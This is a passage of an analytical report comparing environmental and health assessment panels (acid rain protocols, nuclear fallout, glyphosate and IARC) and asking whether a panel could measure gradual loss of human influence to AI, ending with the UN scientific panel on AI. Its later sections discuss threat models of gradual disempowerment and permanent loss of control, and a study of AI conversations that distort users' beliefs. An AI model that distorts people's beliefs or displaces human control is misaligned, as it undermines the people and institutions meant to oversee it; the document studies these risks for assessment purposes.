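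In Oslo in 1994, governments signed a second sulphur protocol that used such calculations. Reaching the critical load everywhere was technically impossible, so negotiators worked from a scenario that closed 60% of the gap between deposition in 1990 and the critical loads. Germany agreed to cut its sulphur emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, while Greece and Portugal, whose sulphur did less damage, had to do almost nothing. Governments still bargained over the results, and Britain got until 2010 to reach its cut of 80%, although the scenario was for 2000.

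The two protocols covered the same pollutant and many of the same countries, so the difference between them is good evidence of what assessment can do. In 1985 all the parties accepted the same arbitrary percentage cut, while in 1994 countries accepted very different cuts that roughly followed a map of ecological damage.

It is harder to show that assessment reduced sulphur emissions. Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% since the 1990s, according to Syke, Finland's environment institute. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, credit coordinated policy, particularly under the convention. Peringe Grennfelt helped to write the 1988 definition of critical loads, so he is well informed but not neutral. Emissions also fell because heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989 and because British power companies, after privatisation,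 switched from coal to cheaper gas. A European Community law of 1988 had already required Britain to cut sulphur from its existing large plants by 60% by 2003, and the Community's court could enforce it.

Nitrogen also acidifies soil and water, and the same convention and monitoring network covered it, but Syke puts the fall in nitrogen emissions at only 50%. Most sulphur came from a limited number of chimneys, where operators could fit scrubbers or burn cleaner fuel, while much of the nitrogen came from millions of vehicles and farms. The assessors were equally capable for both pollutants, so the number of sources and the cost of controlling them probably explain much of the difference.

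### Nuclear fallout and the partial test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and it exploded with more than twice the expected force. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. A United Nations history of disarmament dates the first proposals for a separate agreement on nuclear testing to that year, so the demand for a ban came before any international assessment.

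In December 1955 the General Assembly created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which first met the following March, according to the UN Information Service (2006). Fifteen countries sent scientists, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only three that had tested nuclear weapons. The committee collected measurements from governments and reported to the Assembly. It could not inspect test sites, and no government had to respond to its findings.

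UNSCEAR reported in 1958 that fallout gave the average person much less radiation than natural sources did, but it could not rule out that even tiny doses cause leukaemia and genetic damage. If they do, a small dose to everyone on earth would harm many people, though no doctor could trace any one case to a particular bomb. Fallout was therefore a diffuse risk, even though the explosions that produced it were obvious.

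The Soviet member wanted the 1958 report to call for an immediate end to testing. The majority refused, but agreed to say that ending the contamination would benefit human health, adding that the decision involved matters outside the committee's work. In a United Nations debate that autumn, the sponsors of a draft resolution commended the committee and asked it to keep reporting. In its second report, in 1962, the committee said more bluntly that a final end to tests would benefit present and future generations because nobody could prevent the harm from global fallout.

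On 5 August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, and the UN Information Service both say, in nearly the same words, that UNSCEAR's two reports laid the scientific grounds for the treaty, but neither is an independent judge of a UN committee.

Accounts of the negotiations suggest a different explanation. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970), the three powers opened talks in Geneva in October 1958 and ended them in January 1962 without a treaty. Later talks stalled over inspections, according to an IAEA history. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, indicated that he might accept two or three inspections a year, but the talks deadlocked again within weeks. In May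 1963, a group of 34 American senators proposed offering a partial ban instead.

A partial ban removed the need for on-site inspections. The Americans had wanted to inspect suspicious sites because an underground explosion can be mistaken for an earthquake, but a test in the open air scatters debris that other countries can detect from their own territory. The ban also required little sacrifice from the signatories, who could keep developing weapons through underground tests and did so for decades. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both leaders a reason to want some kind of agreement.

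The tests that spread the most fallout were also the easiest to detect. Negotiators would have drawn up much the same treaty whether they wanted to protect health or avoid inspections, so its terms don't show which concern mattered more. The behaviour of governments is better evidence. The three powers voluntarily stopped testing in late 1958, soon after UNSCEAR's first report, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history, though nobody had shown fallout to be any safer. France and China had the same reports but refused to sign, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. These newer nuclear powers would have given up more, relative to what they had already learned, by moving their tests underground.

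Some historians argue that governments that wanted to keep testing supported the committee to delay a ban. This is a plausible account of its origins. If that was the plan, it worked only for a while, because a committee with members from both blocs made it hard for any government to dismiss warnings about fallout as enemy propaganda.

Békés (2018), in *The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, argues that the treaty belongs among the great environmental agreements because it solved the problem of nuclear pollution. The treaty did largely solve it, and UNSCEAR later estimated that the average annual dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, a few per cent of the natural dose, and has since fallen to about 0.005. But public alarm and the option of testing underground probably contributed more to this success than the committee's reports did.

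### Glyphosate and the International Agency for Research on Cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judges whether chemicals and other exposures can cause cancer. It describes its method in the preamble to its *Monographs* (IARC, 2019). About every five years, an advisory group recommends what to review. For each volume, the agency then picks a working group of scientists without conflicts of interest, who meet in Lyon for about eight days and try to reach consensus. Companies and health agencies may send observers, but only the working group evaluates the evidence. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the text doesn't need government approval.

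IARC identifies hazards, things that can cause cancer, but does not estimate risk, the probability that a given exposure will lead to cancer. Processed meat is in the same top category as tobacco because the evidence that it causes cancer is about as strong, even though tobacco causes far more cancer. The agency makes no recommendations on regulation or legislation, but its preamble states that finding a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health".

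In March 2015 an IARC working group classified glyphosate, the main ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans", the second-highest category. The group found limited evidence in people, mainly of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. The EPA disagreed, saying it had "considered a significantly more extensive and relevant dataset", as KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026) reports. The EPA also considers the doses people are likely to receive, so the two bodies disagree partly because they are answering different questions.

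California law gave the classification unusual force. Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals known to cause cancer. OEHHA's *Glyphosate to be Listed under Proposition 65*, a notice from the state office that keeps the list of these chemicals, explains that the law requires the office to include certain substances that IARC identifies. The office received 9,183 comments relevant to glyphosate, but it could not reject IARC's finding in response. It listed the chemical on 7 July 2017.

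Monsanto argued in court that California had unlawfully handed its authority to a foreign body. A state appeals court rejected this argument in *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018, Justia). The court reasoned in part that voters had chosen automatic listing partly because they thought state agencies were failing to protect them, according to the National Law Review.

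Glyphosate is still on California's list, but the state can't enforce the cancer warning that was supposed to follow from the listing. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled by two votes to one that forcing glyphosate sellers to give the warning violated their freedom of speech, according to ELR's case note *National Ass'n of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). The National Law Review quotes the judges' objection to warnings about a potential risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body".

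The classification had a much larger effect through private lawsuits. People with lymphoma sued Monsanto, and then Bayer, which bought it in 2018, for failing to warn them. KBIA attributes more than 100,000 cases to IARC's decision. Only a couple of dozen reached juries, with mixed results, but one jury in Georgia awarded $2.1 billion, according to the Associated Press report on WFTV, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*. Bayer had earlier agreed to pay between $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion to settle over 100,000 claims, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026). Bayer also removed glyphosate from the Roundup it makes for home gardens.

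On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court barred the main argument in these cases. John Durnell, a Missouri man who had used Roundup for about 20 years, had won $1.25 million because the label did not warn of cancer. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, explains that federal law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Seven justices held that the EPA-approved label was itself a federal requirement. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the real requirement was the general federal ban on misleading labels, which a state jury could enforce without adding to it. The majority ruled that the EPA's view of the label governs, without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer.

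In October a Missouri jury sided with Bayer in the first Roundup trial since that ruling. On 20 November a judge in the state approved a nationwide settlement of up to $7.25 billion, paid over as long as 21 years, though opponents could still appeal. Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on age, exposure and the severity of the illness. Bayer admits no wrongdoing. The EPA is updating its own assessment, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell expects it to slip into 2027. In papers not yet peer reviewed, researchers at the National Institutes of Health wrote that glyphosate "may be a carcinogen" but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study.

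Critics see the episode as a warning about panels. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that IARC systematically overstates hazards and so distorts regulation and litigation. The objection has some merit, because "probably carcinogenic" describes the strength of the evidence, but a juror could easily mistake it for the odds of getting cancer. It may also be true that some sectors dismiss findings that affect their interests, as IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) says.

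The classification alone was not enough to produce this result. The same working group put the insecticide malathion in the same category, and another group added red meat later in 2015, but neither finding led to a comparable wave of lawsuits. Glyphosate had been in wide use for decades, one wealthy company had dominated its sale, and plaintiffs' lawyers obtained internal documents that made the company look bad to juries. Even then, Bayer changed only the garden product, for which other weedkillers were available. Farmers still use glyphosate, and KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order to boost its domestic production.

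### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

IARC's finding persuaded some juries but not the EPA. *Global environmental assessments* (Mitchell et al., 2006) offers an explanation of why the same assessment can influence one audience but not another. It found that influence depends on whether potential users judge an assessment salient, credible and legitimate. An assessment is salient to people if it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time, credible if they believe the evidence and the experts, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took their interests into account.

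Users judge these qualities, and different users may judge the same assessment differently. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Information as Influence*, an earlier paper from the same project, that rules about who takes part and what a report covers can help an assessment achieve enough of all three for a given audience. Cash, Clark and colleagues add in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that improving one can harm another. Admitting government delegates may make a report more legitimate to their governments but less credible to scientists. Restricting the report to questions with firm answers protects its credibility but may leave out what a minister needs to know.

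The acid rain protocols fit this account well. Countries supplied their own maps of critical loads, so they had less reason to see the results as imposed from abroad. RAINS addressed the question negotiators faced, which was how much each country should cut. UNSCEAR had Soviet and American members and was credible to both sides, but negotiators could not learn from its reports how to verify a ban.

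The book compares case studies by different researchers on subjects including climate change, biosafety, toxic chemicals and water management. The researchers traced how an assessment reached particular audiences and looked for changes in what those people discussed, believed or did. Comparing audiences is sensible because it holds the science constant, so a researcher can ask why one group used a forecast that another ignored.

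Every case in the book involved an assessment, so the book cannot show what would have happened without one. The cases were not a random sample, and the researchers had no common scale for measuring credibility or legitimacy. Without one, they may infer that people found a report credible from the fact that they acted on it, which would make the theory true by definition. People may also doubt a report because they dislike its consequences. Monsanto, for example, had billions of dollars at stake in rejecting IARC's finding. A fair test would require measuring users' opinions of the process before they learned its result.

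### Five cases compared

| | Link to a decision | Cost of acting | Measurable quantity | Outside enforcers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Strong, through the treaty | Fell quickly | Chlorine, ozone, CFC production | Trade restrictions | CFC use nearly ended |
| Climate | Weak in the treaties, stronger in some national laws | High, but falling for electricity | Emissions, temperature | Some national courts | Shared goals and units, but higher emissions |
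| Acid rain | Weak in 1985, strong in 1994 | Moderate for sulphur, higher for nitrogen | Deposition and critical loads | European Community law | Sulphur fell by 80%, nitrogen by 50% |
| Fallout | Weak | Low for the powers that signed | Radiation dose | None | Signatories moved tests underground |
| Glyphosate | Automatic in California, none at the EPA | Low for gardens, high for farms | No agreed measure of total harm | American juries, until 2026 | Large settlements, but farm use continues |

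The cost of acting fits these outcomes best. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons within a case, where the assessors were the same and people made the cheaper change. Sulphur emissions fell more than nitrogen emissions. Bayer replaced glyphosate in its garden products but not in its farm products. Under the ozone treaty, governments ended CFC use but did not restrict nitrous oxide.

Action seems to follow the science more closely when the science is strongly linked to a decision. Governments cut sulphur emissions after both protocols, but only the second allocated the cuts according to where the damage was. That kind of agreement may require a measurable quantity, but having one is not enough, since scientists measure carbon dioxide very precisely and emissions have still risen. Outside enforcers helped in several cases, but the nuclear powers moved their tests underground without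 any.

Cost is not entirely separate from assessment, because assessors sometimes lowered it. The ozone treaty's technology panel did so, and the RAINS computer model of acid rain helped governments find cheaper ways to divide up emission cuts.

Five cases are too few to support more than a tentative ranking. If each of the four possible causes in the table could only be present or absent, there would be 16 combinations, and five cases could cover at most five. The entries also involve judgement, and another reader might call the cost of sulphur controls high. The cases are not independent either, since the diplomats who designed the ozone agreements borrowed the acid rain convention's approach of a general treaty first and limits later. All five are also well known, in part because action followed. Historians have less reason to study a panel whose reports led to no action, so the table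 probably makes assessment look more effective than it usually is.

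## Whether human influence can be assessed as emissions are

Human influence is the degree to which people's choices and participation still steer the institutions they live under. Nobody has a figure for it comparable to the weight of sulphur a Norwegian lake receives each year, which a minister can accept even while disputing the remedy. A panel would need something like that figure before it could report that human influence was declining. The table shows the measures available to assessors of the ozone layer and of carbon dioxide.

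| | Ozone layer | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dobson units (100 equal a layer of pure ozone 1 mm thick at ground level) | Parts per million of air |
| Instrument | Spectrophotometers since the 1920s, satellites since the 1970s | Infrared analysers, in Hawaii since 1958 |
| Baseline | Usually the level in 1980 | About 280 parts per million before industry, from air trapped in ice |
| Causal model | Chlorine destroys ozone in reactions that chemists can repeat in a laboratory | The gas absorbs heat radiation by an amount that physicists can calculate |
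| Attribution | Production records for each chemical | Records of the fuel each country burns |
| Threshold | Below 220 Dobson units counts as an ozone hole | Governments chose 1.5°C and 2°C |

Some of these entries are conventions. Scientists use 220 Dobson units as the threshold for the ozone hole because they had not seen values that low over Antarctica before 1979. Climate assessors have also moved their baseline. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues explain in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025) that the panel's third assessment measured future warming from 1990, while later ones use the average for 1850–1900. But both measures are in degrees, so anyone can convert the older figures to the newer baseline by adding the 0.6°C that the world had already warmed by 1990.

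### Looking for a unit

One proposal is to measure a person's power in bits. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whichever of them the person happens to want. With the settings they prefer, the formula is

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Each C is the chance that the person attains one possible goal, reduced if attaining it takes a long time. Leaving aside delays and goals already attained, someone who can secure any one of eight outcomes for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If each attempt worked only half the time, the squares of the C values would add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2, which gives 1 bit.

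A second formula combines people's scores and gives the most weight to the least powerful. With its inequality setting at 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2 bits. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the combined figure falls to about 0.9 bits, but a government that simply added up the scores would report no change, because the total is still 6. Heitzig and Potham chose a strong aversion to inequality because disempowerment is their main worry.

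The formulas also require a model of how the world responds to people's actions and of how people would pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham designed them for AI systems that plan inside such a model, and nobody has one for a whole country. There is therefore a possible unit for human influence, but no way to measure it across a country.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) made a more practical attempt, examining 1.5 million real conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, over about a week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs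 in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that beliefs had become distorted in 0.048%.

These counts have stated definitions and margins of error, but they measure something narrower than the loss of influence over institutions. A civil servant may hold accurate beliefs and act on her own values long after her office has stopped needing her judgement. Asking people whether they are satisfied would not measure that loss either, since users gave above-average approval to conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

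Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the case for gradual disempowerment, propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much of what people widely read and watch humans make, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI have become. For politics, they would track AI's role in courts, policy-making and security forces, the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

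Statisticians could count some of these things. Others are harder to interpret. Laws, for example, were growing more complex long before anyone used AI to draft them. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is close to what a panel would be trying to measure, so naming it as an indicator leaves open how to measure it.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack external reference points for many of these systems. They also list as an open question how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Suppose two caseworkers each accept 95% of an AI system's recommendations. One studies every file and usually agrees, while the other clicks "approve" without studying the files. An indicator based on acceptance rates would give both the same score.

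### Baselines, responsibility and thresholds

Scientists can use air trapped in Antarctic ice to work out how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere held before anyone measured it. No similar record exists of how many caseworkers in 2020 could have decided a claim without software, so a panel that starts late may permanently lack part of its baseline.

Human influence has no obvious natural state to return to. In 1900 very few women could vote in national elections, and colonial governments ruled much of the world. A panel that used 1900 as its baseline might report a large increase in human influence, one that used 2020 might report a decline, and both could be right. Climate scientists can reconcile reports that use different baselines by adding a constant, but these panels would also have to agree on whose influence counted and for how much.

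Responsibility is hard to divide for a different reason. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so countries' contributions can be added up. Suppose a benefits office comes to depend on AI after the finance ministry cuts the office's staff, a company sells it a system and a court accepts the system's decisions. Any of the three might have prevented this, and no measurement can show that the ministry caused 40% of it. A panel could still record what each did, which might be enough for a legislature deciding whom to regulate.

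Kulveit and colleagues also leave open the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even for military systems alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority.

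Asking whether people could reverse the change may provide part of an answer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of restoring it. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may still have effective rights to decide, alternatives to the system they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A panel could check for these in a particular office or country without first measuring human influence as a whole.

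### An unsettled mechanism

Temperature records are useful to climate assessors because physicists have a causal model that links carbon dioxide to warming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a very simple model for the gradual loss of control, in which AI systems with general capabilities displace human labour and people then lose autonomy. Economists can study the displacement with employment data, but whether it leads to a loss of autonomy depends on how governments and citizens respond. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step in such a chain does not support the whole chain.

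In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the loss worse. They leave out much of how people respond, by interpreting what is happening to them and organising against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so AI is likely to spread through them at different speeds.

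He adds that some people may become attached to AI companions and defend the technology, while others may feel that it threatens their freedom and resist it. He therefore expects disempowerment in some places and backlash or regulation in others. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause by anticipating very advanced AI, and that redirects the technology before it arrives.

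The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolt, but mostly to explain why they might fail, for example because automated security forces could predict unrest and stop it early. But Jedlička's historical examples do not show that resistance succeeds. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the mechanisation of textiles and farming continued. He also offers no predictive model, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His paper gives good reasons to doubt that a decline would be smooth, but weaker reasons to think it would stop.

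This dispute would make early data hard for a panel to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes 5% of a certain kind of decision and that its share grows by 20% in the first year. If growth continues at that rate, the share will be 10.4% after four years and 77% after fifteen. If opposition strengthens as the share rises, slowing growth until the share levels off at 30%, it will be 9.9% after four years and about 26% after fifteen. No survey is likely to distinguish 10.4% from 9.9%. A panel reporting in year four would have to publish both projections and say what evidence might later show which is right, such as slower growth in places with strong unions.

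Climate scientists also began with an uncertain mechanism. In 1990 the IPCC estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Every figure in that range was a rise in temperature, but researchers disagree about whether a loss of human influence would tend to correct itself. A panel could therefore have high confidence that many offices no longer had enough staff to work without AI, but low confidence about how this would affect democracy.

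The panel's own reports could also change the outcome. Jedlička notes that economic indices and models sometimes help create what they are meant to measure. Ozone does not react to reports about it, but if a panel ranked agencies by their number of trained caseworkers, managers might keep people on the payroll who never decided a case. An alarming projection might also provoke resistance that keeps it from coming true, and critics would then say the panel had been wrong.

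### Twenty agencies

An example with invented numbers shows how much a panel could still establish. Suppose twenty agencies each make 5% of a state's decisions on benefits, and all of them start with staff who could decide cases without AI. Every year, two agencies stop maintaining that ability by letting experienced caseworkers retire and training their successors only to run the software. Parliament has said that no more than 50% of decisions should come from agencies that could not decide cases without AI.

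After five years, ten agencies have lost the ability and the state is at its limit. In the sixth year, the total reaches twelve agencies and 60% of decisions. Each agency's change affects no more than 5% of decisions, so an official who reviews the changes one at a time has no more reason to object than an official who reviews a single road through caribou habitat.

| Number | Could a panel observe it? |
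|---|---|
| Twenty agencies with 5% of decisions each | Yes, from case records, if every decision counts equally |
| Two agencies a year losing the ability | Yes, by testing them, once someone has defined the ability |
| 50% of decisions in year five and 60% in year six | Yes, by adding up the agencies |
| The limit of 50% | No, because it is a judgement about how much dependence is acceptable |

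The panel could test an agency by asking it to switch off the software for a week while staff decide a sample of cases. Suppose the staff are as accurate as usual but decide only a third as many cases. The panel can report that figure, but whether the agency is still "able to decide" depends on how long claimants can reasonably wait for their money.

Counting every decision equally is also a choice. Suppose four of the agencies handle disability and housing, and Parliament counts each of their decisions three times as much as a decision by any other agency. The state then reaches the 50% limit in year three if those four are the first to lose their trained staff, and in year seven if they are the last.

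The loss of these skills may not matter. Sharma and colleagues note that someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite positioning has lost a skill without losing power. Whether the same is true of benefits agencies depends on how easily the state could change course. The agencies have probably lost little control if a rival supplier could take over within a month, but they have lost a good deal if only one company can run their systems and new caseworkers need five years of training. A panel could check how quickly the supplier could be replaced and how long caseworkers take to train.

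A panel that reported every six years could also warn Parliament too late. If its first report came before any agency had changed, it would publish a figure of 0% and then one of 60%. To warn Parliament before the limit was reached, it would need to publish simple counts every year, even if its full assessments took longer.

### How climate assessors handle values

Research alone cannot determine what counts as "dangerous", the word used in the UN climate convention's objective. When IPCC authors took this up for the third assessment, published in 2001, they concluded that no single measure, such as economic loss, could capture everything people cared about. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, describes the method they used instead. Several of these researchers had worked on the method, so they know it first-hand but are not neutral judges of it.

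The IPCC sorted climate risks into five "reasons for concern". These are harm to unique systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total worldwide damage, and large abrupt events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Each has its own column in a diagram with temperature on the vertical axis. The columns change from white through yellow to red as the risk rises, and since 2014 purple has marked very high risk. The IPCC left out green because it might suggest that some warming was safe.

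This arrangement lets readers disagree about values while using the same evidence. Readers can look at different columns depending on whether they care most about coral or economic damage. For the fourth assessment, authors listed seven criteria for deciding which risks mattered but applied six, leaving the seventh, the importance of the system at risk, to policymakers.

The definitions still depend on values. For a 2019 report on land, the experts agreed that a risk was "moderate" if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares. They had to choose the figure of a million, but publishing it at least let critics propose a different one and see what changed.

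The land report also used structured expert elicitation, a set of procedures for collecting experts' judgements while limiting the influence of status and group pressure. Eight authors drew on a shared database of more than 300 papers. In the first round, each privately estimated the temperatures at which a risk moved from one level to the next, and gave reasons. In the second, they saw everyone's answers without names and could revise their own. In the third, they discussed the remaining differences with a facilitator until they agreed. More than 110 authors from almost 40 countries contributed to the later version for the sixth assessment, according to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*.

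The diagrams have changed as evidence has accumulated. In 2001 authors thought the risk of large abrupt events became high at about 5.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. By 2018 they put that threshold below 2°C, largely because of new research on ice sheets. But early authors did not document their methods systematically, and Marbaix and colleagues found that the detailed reasoning behind some judgements may now be impossible to recover. A new panel would do well to record its methods and reasoning from the start. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a later change in its warnings reflected new facts or different authors.

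The same approach would suit human influence in one respect, because a panel could report on people's ability to run public services, challenge official decisions and earn a living without combining them into a single score. But there would be no common vertical axis. Temperature works for climate because researchers can relate many different harms to it. A panel on human influence would probably need a different axis for each column, such as the share of benefit decisions in the twenty agencies. The IPCC has sometimes based its own diagrams on sea level or carbon dioxide instead of temperature.

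Elicitation cannot make up for missing research either. One method that Zommers and colleagues describe, the Classical Model, tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. Such questions would be easy to write about staffing or backlogs in welfare offices. But an expert who predicts backlogs accurately may be no better than anyone else at judging whether automation weakens democracy, and few questions about that have known answers. Eight experts could agree on a precise threshold with almost no evidence for it.

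### Assessors who rely on AI

Assessment is an obvious candidate for automation because it takes so much labor. The IPCC's sixth assessment needed more than 700 authors to work through tens of thousands of papers. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* proposes ways to use machine learning at every stage of the work, and distinguishes the "addressable" limitations of language models from the "inherent" ones. Background material that the IPCC (2026) prepared for its own workshops covers the UN's ethical principles for AI and the approach of the IPCC's report on cities.

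*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* argues that the IPCC's choices about AI are more than technical, because the IPCC has the social function of creating a shared basis of reality. That concern would be greater for a panel on human influence. If its authors could no longer check AI summaries, they would depend on AI in the way they were supposed to warn about. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate a similar problem in government, where people may need more AI to review an AI system's decisions. They disclose that they used Claude and ChatGPT to help write and edit their paper.

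The study of Claude conversations relied on one Claude model to screen the conversations and another to rate them. The screening missed about a tenth of those with moderate or severe signs of trouble. The ratings came within one level of a human's in more than 95% of cases, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a rater who always answered "mild" would also have been within one level of every human rating except "severe". Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so a company's staff were using its own models to judge its product. The findings may still be right, and people could hardly have read 1.5 million private conversations themselves, but outsiders should repeat the work with other models.

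As a precaution, panel authors could write down their own judgements before seeing an AI summary, much as the land report's experts gave private estimates before seeing anyone else's. They could also use systems from several developers, although models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes.

Random checks would help catch papers that software wrongly rejects. Suppose the software rejects 20,000 papers, and authors read 300 of these at random and find none they needed. They can then be about 95% confident that it wrongly rejected no more than 1% of them. That could still mean 200 missing papers, and a systematic error might hide most of the research from one region or in one language, so the authors should sample regions and languages separately.

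The most demanding precaution would be to have a separate team write one chapter of each report without AI and compare it with the assisted version. This would reveal some errors and keep enough people able to do the work. It would also be slow and expensive, and a panel short of money would be as tempted to drop it as the agencies were to stop training caseworkers.

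## The UN scientific panel on AI: mandate, first report and limits

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has to report every year. A panel that reported every six years could miss most of the change in the twenty agencies. The UN panel's 40 members wrote their first report in about six weeks. Governments gave them a very broad subject and few means of investigating it.

### Resolution 79/325

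The panel's legal basis is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, which governments adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their judgement, both as candidates and throughout their term.

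Several other provisions affect how well the panel could handle a slow, diffuse risk.

| Provision | Consequence for a slow, diffuse risk |
|---|---|
| Members synthesise and analyse existing research | The panel has no mandate to collect missing data itself |
| One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs as the panel sees fit | It can track a change year by year and give a neglected subject its own brief |
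| Reports are policy-relevant but non-prescriptive | It can describe what a limit on automated decisions would do, but not recommend one |
| Non-military matters only | It cannot study the replacement of soldiers |
| Staff support within existing UN resources, plus voluntary donations | It has no guaranteed budget for long-term work |
| The Assembly may decide on the panel's future at its 82nd session | It could lose its mandate after two annual reports |

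The restriction to existing research may be the most important limit. The IPCC also relies on existing research, but it started with decades of measurements that a panel on human influence would lack.

The panel's mandate excludes military AI, which leaves out part of the subject: the panel could examine the automation of welfare offices and perhaps of civilian policing, but not of armies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have had to treat people tolerably well partly because soldiers can refuse orders.

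The 82nd session opens in September 2027, four months after the panel's second annual report is due. Governments may well renew the mandate, but a body that must show its value within two years has an incentive to choose subjects that produce quick results.

The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended the panel in 2024, wanted quarterly research digests and special reports on emerging risks as well as an annual report. The Assembly made only the annual report compulsory, but it kept the subject broad. Secretary-General António Guterres told the members at their first meeting that their mandate was "intentionally broad" and ran from the most advanced systems to AI's effects on societies and economies, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The loss of human influence clearly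 falls within that mandate.

The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents its report to governments, companies and other groups. The co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary. In 2027 they will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology. The arrangement has no equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's process for turning a panel's findings into binding limits.

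### The appointment vote

The consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

The panel has no power to dictate anything, and UNRIC's *AI explained*, a guide from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The American government may still have reasonably feared that an authoritative UN report would lead to UN rules, since assessments are supposed to influence policy. Despite the vote, the panel includes Americans, such as the computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. But most of the companies whose information the panel needs are based in the United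 States, which opposed its creation.

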